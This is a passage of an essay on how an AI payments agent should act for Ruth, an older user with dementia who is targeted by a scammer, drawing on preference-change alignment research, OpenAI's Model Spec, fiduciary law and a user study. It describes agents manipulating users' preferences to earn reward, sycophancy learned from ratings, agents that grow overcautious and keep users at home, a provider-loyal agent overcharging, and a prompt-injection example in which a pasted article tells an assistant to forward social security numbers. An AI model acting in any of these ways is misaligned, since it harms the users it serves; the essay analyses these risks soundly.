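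Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide the most direct formal treatment of Ruth's problem. In their example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. Their model assigns a person a "reward function", a rule that scores what the agent does, and lets that rule change as her preferences, beliefs or emotions change. The agent's own actions can help to change it. Before the agent can maximise anything, someone has to specify which version of the person does the scoring:

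- serving initial preferences means scoring every step as she would have at the start;
- serving current preferences, which they call real-time reward, means scoring each step as she would at that moment;
- serving final preferences means scoring every step as she would at the end.

Each definition can reward bad behaviour. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. As a sceptic, he scores being left alone at 10 and being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. As a believer, he scores being shown one at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over three steps, leaving him alone scores 30 by his current preferences, while converting him scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An agent serving current preferences would therefore convert him. An agent serving final preferences would do so even over a single step, because the converted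 Bob would score that step at 100. An agent serving initial preferences would leave Bob alone if he started as a sceptic, but would keep him a believer if he started as one.

The paper compares eight definitions. One scores the agent by the preferences the person would have developed without the agent. Another, the paper's own proposal, lets the agent act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as the result of doing nothing. Here is how five of them might apply to Ruth's taxi outings.

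| Whose preferences the agent serves | Probable decision | Difficulty in Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Initial: Ruth at 74 | Refuse, if "live frugally" covered outings | Holds her to an old view even if she had good reason to change it |
| Current: Ruth at each moment | Book them | Rewards the agent for making her easier to please, perhaps by talking her into liking television |
| Final: Ruth at the end of her life | Depends on what she wants then | Makes Ruth at her most impaired the judge of all the earlier years |
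| Ruth as she would have become without the agent | Book them | Counts changes that the disease or the neighbour caused as natural |
| Every version of Ruth | Don't book them, if Ruth at 74 would object | One old objection is enough to keep her at home |

The usual argument for final preferences assumes that people's wants become more refined over time, which is a poor assumption in progressive dementia. The cautious rule in the last row is also less neutral than it looks, because it treats doing nothing as safe. If Ruth can't book a taxi herself, an agent that does nothing enforces the old instruction.

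Kanwal and Tran (2026) extend this work in *Constructive Alignment*, dividing preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values, all of which can change through contact with an AI system. They argue that designers should regulate how a system influences these changes, and that people should be able to endorse the results on reflection. This standard would rule out an agent talking Ruth into liking television so that it has less to do. It gives less guidance if the disease has changed her preferences and she can no longer reflect on the change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers changing values across whole populations, and notes that alignment methods still tend to aim at a fixed target.

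### Where the calculation stops

The conflict over the $18,000 payment comes from a false belief, so the agent doesn't have to decide whose preferences count. Carroll and colleagues think it would be odd to call a change of belief a change in what someone wants, and suggest that an agent could score its actions by what the person would think of them if her beliefs were correct. The agent's remaining uncertainty is about the caller, and it can reduce that by checking.

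For the taxi outings there is no fact to check, so q is zero and a delay only adds d to the cost. The agent could still try to use the formula by letting p stand for the weight it gives to Ruth's present values. Suppose p is 0.7, which leaves a weight of 0.3 for her values at 74. Losing a month of outings would be as bad for Ruth now as losing $600, and Ruth at 74 would have regarded the fares as $400 wasted. Booking costs 0.3 × $400 = $120 and refusing costs 0.7 × $600 = $420, so the agent should book.

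This calculation has the same form as the earlier one, but the 0.7 is no longer the probability of a fact. Nothing the agent could learn from the police, a doctor or Ruth's bank would show that it should have been 0.4. The dollar amounts are just as doubtful, because there is no common scale for comparing the strength of Ruth's feelings at 74 and at 81. If her younger self would have minded the outings as much as losing $2,000, booking would cost $600 and the agent should refuse.

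Carroll and colleagues show that even complete information about each version of a person might not settle the matter. They describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. After exercising, she feels energetic and wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. They give Diana the same scores as Bob, so no rule based only on the scores can treat the two cases differently. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and would be appalled by an agent that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

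Ruth's disease may have freed her from a fear of poverty that spoiled much of her life, or it may have taken away a principle she was proud of and left her enjoying drives she would have been ashamed to want. The fares, her enjoyment and her earlier disapproval could be the same either way. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory that resolves such cases. But a relative who books the taxi has made a judgment about Ruth's life, and an agent that books it because $120 is less than $420 has also made one through its choice of weights.

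## AI agents acting for an impaired user

Ruth's agent would already have rules for handling conflicting instructions when she first used it. AI developers train their models to rank instructions from different sources, and firms that sell payments agents usually build them on those models. How the agent responds to Ruth at 81 therefore depends partly on decisions that neither she nor her daughters made.

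### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. It ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from the developer who built the product, then those from the user. Text that a model only reads, such as a web page or a quoted email, has no authority unless OpenAI, the developer or the user gives it some.

Under the October 2025 version, an instruction stops applying if a later message at the same level contradicts it. "Never pay strangers who telephone" and "send the investigator $18,000" both come from Ruth as the user, so the later order to pay would replace the rule. This suits most people, such as a traveler who asks for a window seat and then decides on the aisle. But the ranking depends only on who sent each message and when, not on whether Ruth was equally able to decide both times.

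Other parts of the document give the agent reasons to hesitate:

- it should ask for confirmation before a costly action if the order seems at odds with the user's intent, looks like a mistake or has an unclear origin;
- if the user's goals are unclear, it should try to avoid costs that nobody can undo;
- it may politely object to a request that seems bad for the user, while "remaining respectful of the user's final decisions".

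An agent following these rules would probably ask Ruth whether she really wanted to pay, and she would say yes. Mrs Philipp confirmed both of her payments when Barclays phoned her. Asking for confirmation is a good way to catch a typing error or a misunderstanding, but a coached victim will confirm the payment because she intends to make it.

OpenAI also requires an agent and its user to agree on a scope, which covers what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must stop and ask. The agent must stay within this scope even when going further would apparently help the user. If Ruth authorised her agent to pay bills and fill in forms, it could not ring her daughter about the investigator without Ruth's approval. This protects users from software that takes over their lives for their own good, but it also means that an agent can protect Ruth at 81 only in ways she has approved.

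Every scope must have a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new one. If Ruth's scope came up for renewal when she was 81, she might not be able to understand what she was approving. The agent would then either stop working when she most needed it, as human agents had to before durable powers of attorney existed, or continue under terms the neighbour had read out to her.

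The firm that sells the agent could store Ruth's rule about callers as a developer instruction, which outranks a user's, so her later messages could not cancel it. This would be a self-binding directive in software, and it would work well against the investigator. But if the firm stored "live frugally" in the same way, Ruth would need the approval of its customer service department to visit the coast.

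OpenAI has revised its guidance on vulnerable users several times. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 version extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania. Under that version, models should acknowledge a person's feelings without reinforcing false or harmful beliefs, and should not encourage isolation. An update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This guidance could help an agent talk to Ruth about the investigator, but whether to send the money if she still believes in him afterwards is a separate decision.

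Teenagers get more specific protection. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 that put safety first even when it conflicts with other goals. It would be hard to do the same for adults with dementia. A teenager can state an age at sign-up, and the protection ends at 18, but Ruth's capacity varies with the decision and the time of day. A "dementia mode" that her daughter could switch on would also give the daughter something like parental controls over Ruth.

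Written rules also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how closely they do. A model could pass such tests and still send Ruth's money if the rules allowed the payment once she had confirmed it.

### The company behind the agent

Legal scholars have asked whether the duties of human agents could fill some of these gaps. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares AI agents with the agents that the law already recognises. A human agent may do what the principal has expressly authorised and whatever else the agent reasonably understands to be necessary for the task. For example, an agent told to send a document by overnight mail may choose the courier, but if the principal set a limit of $100 and the agent spent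 $150, the agent might have to pay the extra $50.

Implied authority covers what instructions leave out, so it doesn't help when Ruth explicitly orders her agent to send $18,000. It would help if she had only told the agent to deal with anything urgent, because an agent that knew her rule about callers could not reasonably take that as permission to pay the investigator. The comparison with human agents is also limited in practice, because a human agent who oversteps can lose money or go to prison, and software can't. Someone else has to pay for the software's mistakes, and Ruth would need to know who before she relied on it.

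Riedl and Desai also worry about loyalty. They imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the agent's provider has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The user may never find out, and someone with dementia is less likely than most to notice. If Ruth's agent booked a partner firm's taxis at $50 a trip when others charged $40, her $400 a month would buy eight outings instead of ten.

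Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers of long-term AI assistants are their users' fiduciaries. A fiduciary has undertaken to act for someone who can't adequately protect herself, and has discretion over that person's important interests. Lange thinks developers fit this description because they control how the assistant behaves, users can't inspect that control, and the product encourages reliance. He includes a user's decision-making capacity among the interests at stake. On his account, developers would owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and these duties would become more demanding as use became longer and more personal.

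An agent that has handled Ruth's affairs for seven years is a strong example. On Lange's account, its developer could wrong her even if she lost nothing, for instance by designing the agent to keep her talking. But legal scholars still dispute whether digital services should count as fiduciaries, and Lange leaves open what happens when users run a model on their own computers. Noam Kolt, whom Lange cites, analyses AI agents in terms of similar problems of authority, hidden information and divided loyalty.

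Fiduciary duties would help more with excluding the company's interests than with deciding which of Ruth's wishes to follow. A loyal agent might refuse to book the taxis because Ruth once wrote "live frugally", or book them because she now wants to see the sea. The duty of care gives a little more guidance. A developer whose customers use its product into their eighties can expect some of them to develop dementia, and could ask each customer in advance what the agent should do if that happens.

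The way companies train models may also bias an agent towards obeying or refusing. Lange cites research showing that models trained on human ratings tend to flatter their users. Ruth would probably rate an agent highly on the day it paid the investigator and badly on the day it refused. She might discover the loss only months later, or never. Training on her ratings would therefore teach the agent to obey her latest order. A company that feared lawsuits or bad publicity might instead train its agent to refuse, because newspapers are much more likely to report the theft of $18,000 than a refusal that kept an old woman at home.

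### What older adults and caregivers want

Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025), in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, asked older people who should control an agent like Ruth's. The study, led from Carnegie Mellon University, had 34 participants: 16 older adults who considered themselves healthy, and nine pairs made up of an older adult with memory problems and a family caregiver. Most came from senior centres in poorer areas.

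The researchers showed participants illustrated stories in sessions of about an hour and asked what they thought of the agent's behaviour. In one story, the agent tells a woman that she has been giving her niece unusually large sums. In others, it reports someone's overspending to their spouse, or locks the front door when a man who has wandered off before tries to leave the house.

The healthy participants wanted to be in charge of the agent. A 71-year-old man said an agent "can only do what you tell 'em". Participants with memory problems wanted the agent to take a more active role and speak up for them as they became less able to speak for themselves. A 70-year-old woman suggested including the agent in her legal paperwork while she still had her mental faculties. Caregivers generally wanted control because they felt responsible, although one husband thought a good enough agent should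 share in the decisions.

If Ruth's family felt the same way, Ruth at 74 would want an agent that obeyed her, Ruth at 81 would want one that argued on her behalf, and her daughters would want to make the final decision.

One participant's story shows why an advocate might appeal to someone who depends on others. A friend of hers with memory problems felt that her son and a lawyer had changed her will without consulting her. The friend hesitated to find another lawyer because she was afraid of losing her son's love. The participant thought an agent could raise the matter without the children suspecting that a boyfriend was behind it. Ruth might also be glad to have an agent tell the neighbour for her that she wants to see a lawyer alone. But if people trust an agent because it seems to have no motives of its own, it would also be a useful tool for whoever controlled it.

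The study is better evidence of what people hope and fear than of how many people share those views. It was small, and the agents were imaginary. Participants classified themselves as healthy or impaired. Only one of the nine impaired adults had a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment, and seven of the 16 healthy participants reported memory problems in the questionnaire. The two groups also saw different versions of the stories, one with healthy characters and one with characters who had memory problems. This may explain some of the difference in their answers. The impaired adults took part alongside their caregivers, so they may have found it awkward to say they didn't trust those caregivers.

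Five of the nine caregivers also reported memory problems, so anyone who plans to hand control to a husband or wife may be choosing someone who is declining too.

Many healthy participants were unwilling to adopt an agent yet, and some worried that using one would make dementia more likely. But participants also expected an agent to know them well by the time they needed help. An agent adopted after Ruth's illness began would have no record of her at 74, so it would have to rely on her daughters or her neighbour to say whether her taste for taxis was new.

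### Tests nobody seems to have run

None of this shows what an agent would do if a frightened user told it to pay. No published test from 2026 or earlier appears to involve an AI agent managing money for someone who has dementia or is being coached by a scammer.

In the nearest tests, which cover a different kind of attack, security researchers hide hostile instructions in a web page or an email and check whether an agent that reads it obeys them. OpenAI gives the example of a user who pastes in an article about productivity and asks for a summary. The article's last line is an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The assistant should write the summary and ask about the strange request.

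This defence relies on separating the user's words from everyone else's. The investigator gets round it by persuading Ruth to give the order herself. An agent could therefore ignore every instruction on a hostile web page and still send him the money.

A useful test would include coached victims and honest people making similar requests, with impaired and unimpaired people in both groups. It would have to count wrongful refusals as well as wrongful payments, since an agent that blocked every large transfer would stop all the fraud but also prevent legitimate purchases, such as a house. The coached victims should lie as real ones do, by claiming to be paying for a kitchen or helping a relative. Researchers could hire actors or have another AI model play the parts. However, a model might portray a user with dementia as confused in every sentence, whereas Ruth can discuss her investigator sensibly.

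The test should also span more than one conversation, because an agent that persuades Ruth on Monday has achieved little if she has forgotten by Tuesday and the caller rings again.

### Predicting what Ruth would have chosen

If Ruth can't decide for herself, her agent might try to predict what she would have wanted. In 2014, the medical ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed software for this purpose, called a patient preference predictor. Researchers would ask many people which treatments they would want in various conditions, and work out how the answers varied with characteristics such as age and sex. Doctors could then look up what people similar to a patient who couldn't decide usually preferred.

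The main argument for such a tool is that relatives often guess wrong. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that people deciding for patients predicted the patients' treatment preferences correctly 68% of the time. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized version of the tool. They would further train a language model on material such as one person's own writing and past choices, then use it to predict what that person would want.

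Critics object that a fact about similar people is not one of the patient's own reasons. If 80% of women like Ruth would refuse an operation, doctors who refused it for her on that basis would usually be right, but they would not be acting on anything she believed. Defenders can reply that a daughter's guess also relies partly on what people like her mother tend to want. The personal version answers the objection better because it uses what Ruth wrote and did. But it worsens another problem, which is that most of her record comes from before she was ill.

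Suppose Ruth made 20 purchases a month for seven years, or 1,680 in all, and then took 12 taxi trips in the last three months. Taxi trips would make up less than 1% of her transactions. A model that learned from all of them equally would confidently predict that she would refuse the next taxi, because she used to be so consistent.

Testing the model's accuracy would not expose this fault. Researchers would normally hide some of Ruth's past answers and check whether the model could predict them. Passing this test would show that the model can imitate Ruth at 74, but not whether Ruth at 81 should live by the preferences she had then, which is what Dworkin and Jaworska disagree about.

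Giving recent orders more weight would make the model reflect the present Ruth more closely, but also anything the investigator or the neighbour had talked her into. It would be better to search the record for her reasons. If Ruth at 74 once wrote "I'm terrified of running out of money like my father did", the agent would learn more about the taxis from that sentence than from 1,680 receipts.

Agents can also have access to too little of a user's history. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT shortens very long conversations, keeping the newest and most relevant parts, and that users may not know what the model still has access to. If Ruth's rule about callers was only in an old conversation, the agent could lose access to it without anyone deciding to remove it.

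### Four rules for Ruth's agent

There are now two more elaborate alternatives to the simple rules of obeying the latest order and obeying the recorded wish. Under the first, the agent follows Ruth's present values when her words conflict with them. Under the second, it follows the last decision she made with capacity, and when in doubt, it delays acting and seeks outside help.

| Rule | $18,000 for the "investigator" | New will for the neighbour | Taxi outings |
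|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the latest order | Sends the money | Drafts the will as Ruth dictates it | Books them |
| Obey the recorded wish | Refuses | Won't help her change the old will | Refuses, if "live frugally" covers outings |
| Obey present values over present words | Refuses, and offers to help her report the caller | Asks what she wants for the neighbour and for her daughters, then finds a lawyer | Books them, unless they threaten something she values more |
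| Obey the last decision made with capacity, with delay and help in doubt | Holds the payment while someone checks the caller | Promptly arranges a lawyer and a capacity assessment | Books them if she can decide about taxis; otherwise her old instruction may count against them |

Obeying the latest order is the easiest rule for a company to build and for Ruth to understand. It is also the closest to how OpenAI ranks instructions from the same user, apart from the warnings and requests for confirmation. Obeying the recorded wish is nearly as simple, but an agent following either rule would badly mishandle at least one of Ruth's requests.

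Following present values gives good results in all three cases if the agent has understood Ruth correctly. But it gives the agent an excuse for refusing almost anything, because nearly every purchase conflicts with some value. An agent's inference may also be much harder to challenge than that of a daughter who says "Mum doesn't really want this" and has to defend it to her sister. One safeguard would be to let the agent rely only on something Ruth has said recently while nobody else was involved, and to make it repeat her words to her when it refuses.

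Scammers can manipulate a person's values as well as their beliefs. If the investigator spends a week telling Ruth how brave she is to help the police, she will say that helping the police matters to her. That may be true, but paying the investigator would not help the police.

The last rule gives the agent specific things to look for: a dated decision, evidence of capacity, a fact to check or a person to call. It suits the $18,000 payment, since a short delay would do little harm compared with the possible loss. But the agent could not keep refusing under this rule if Ruth turned out to have capacity, knew the truth about the caller and still wanted to pay, because her order would then be her latest decision made with capacity.

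If Ruth can no longer judge whether she can afford the outings, this rule may lead the agent to follow "live frugally" again when it decides about the taxis. Outside help may not solve the problem, because a doctor can assess her understanding of money but can't say how much her thrift should still count.

### Judging capacity from messages

The fourth rule depends on findings about capacity that an AI agent has no authority to make. A company could program an agent to estimate the probability that Ruth lacks capacity, but nobody has appointed it to decide whether she does, and she has no obvious way to appeal its decision. It also observes her only through a screen or a microphone, so a long pause might be due to confusion, arthritis or an interruption.

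Constant observation makes mistakes more likely. Suppose the agent checks Ruth's messages every day and wrongly flags a healthy person on only 1% of days. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.99^365 ≈ 0.97.

If an agent stopped obeying Ruth after a single flag, the same rule would therefore restrict almost every healthy user within a year. Human carers also make mistakes, but they don't test someone every day and keep the results.

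An agent's record could still be useful to a doctor. Because the agent sees Ruth every day, it might notice that she has started asking several times a week whether the gas bill is paid, which a monthly visitor would miss. It can report the dates and her words, and leave the conclusion to someone who can meet her. Relatives may treat a numerical score as a diagnosis, so it would be safer not to give them one.

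### Other people using Ruth's account

An agent may not know who is giving it instructions. OpenAI's rules give authority to messages from the user, but the neighbour can type on Ruth's tablet while she makes tea. A daughter who once helped with a password may still have it. Voice recognition would show only that Ruth was speaking, and she might be reading a note the investigator had dictated.

Relatives may also instruct the agent openly. If a daughter writes, "Mum is confused, so don't book any more taxis", the agent should treat this as information about Ruth, not as an order, unless Ruth or a court has given the daughter authority over it. The message may be honest, or the daughter may be trying to protect her inheritance. The caregivers whom Chang and colleagues interviewed wanted control because they felt responsible, and an agent designed to please the family could easily give them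 more control than Ruth had agreed to.

With separate accounts, Ruth's daughter could see the bills but not change any instructions. The agent could also require a second person's approval before changing its own rules. These measures could limit the damage from a stolen password even if the agent didn't know who was typing. The neighbour could still persuade Ruth to make the request herself, so the agent would need to ask her about the will when she was alone.

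### One mistake repeated across many users

A bank clerk who misjudges Ruth harms one customer, whereas an agent used by a million people can make the same mistake with all of them. The following figures are invented, but they show the size of the problem. Suppose a million older users each make two unusual payments a year, and one payment in 200 goes to a fraudster. That makes 10,000 fraudulent payments and 1,990,000 genuine ones. An agent that held 90% of the fraudulent payments and only 2% of the genuine ones would produce these results:

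| | Held | Sent at once |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Genuine payments | 39,800 | 1,950,200 |

About four in five of the held payments would be genuine. Holding them for an afternoon might be acceptable, but holding them for months would not. An agent that treated every held payment as a sign of incapacity would do far more harm, because it would put tens of thousands of people under suspicion for paying their builders.

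Fraudsters can also exploit how alike the copies of an agent are. A cover story that fools Ruth's agent will probably fool all the others, whereas one that fools a bank manager may fail with the next. If criminals found a story that cut the detection rate from 90% to 45%, the number of fraudulent payments that went straight through would rise from 1,000 to 5,500 a year, until the company noticed and changed the agent.

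A company that runs a single system can correct it everywhere at once. But the company will hear about stolen money much more often than about missed outings, because an old woman whose agent talks her out of taking a taxi has no fraud to report. If the company adjusts the agent only in response to complaints, the agent may become stricter every year without anyone deciding that it should. The company could find some of the wrongly prevented outings by regularly calling a random sample of users whose requests the agent had refused.

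### Whom the agent may tell

When Ruth insists on paying, her agent may need to get help from someone else, which means revealing something about her. Participants in the Carnegie Mellon study disagreed about this kind of disclosure. A 69-year-old man with memory problems said his children would need to know if he was often making mistakes with money. A 71-year-old woman worried that the agent would "rat you out" to the children about her driving. Caregivers wanted to decide who else heard about the person's decline, and several feared that an agent might report their own remarks to the police.

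OpenAI forbids its models to act on their own as enforcers of law or morality, and gives whistleblowing as an example. An agent under that rule could not report the neighbour to the authorities simply because it disapproved of her. The rule is probably wise, because it is hard to tell affection from exploitation in a few messages. But an agent that can't tell anyone also can't check whether the investigator is real, and a scammer who has told Ruth to keep the matter secret would benefit from the agent's silence.

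Model Rule 1.14 gives lawyers more freedom to speak to others to protect a client, but a lawyer who confides in the wrong relative can face discipline. An AI agent can't be disciplined, so it would be better for Ruth to decide as much as possible in advance.

Ruth's permission could be short: "If I try to send a stranger more than $1,000, ring my friend Helen before you pay, even if I tell you not to." It specifies one person, one kind of event and one action. The agent should tell Ruth when it makes the call, and should give Helen only the amount and what the caller claims to be. If Helen has died or moved in with the neighbour, the agent will need a second name. The permission doesn't allow the agent to tell anyone about the taxis.
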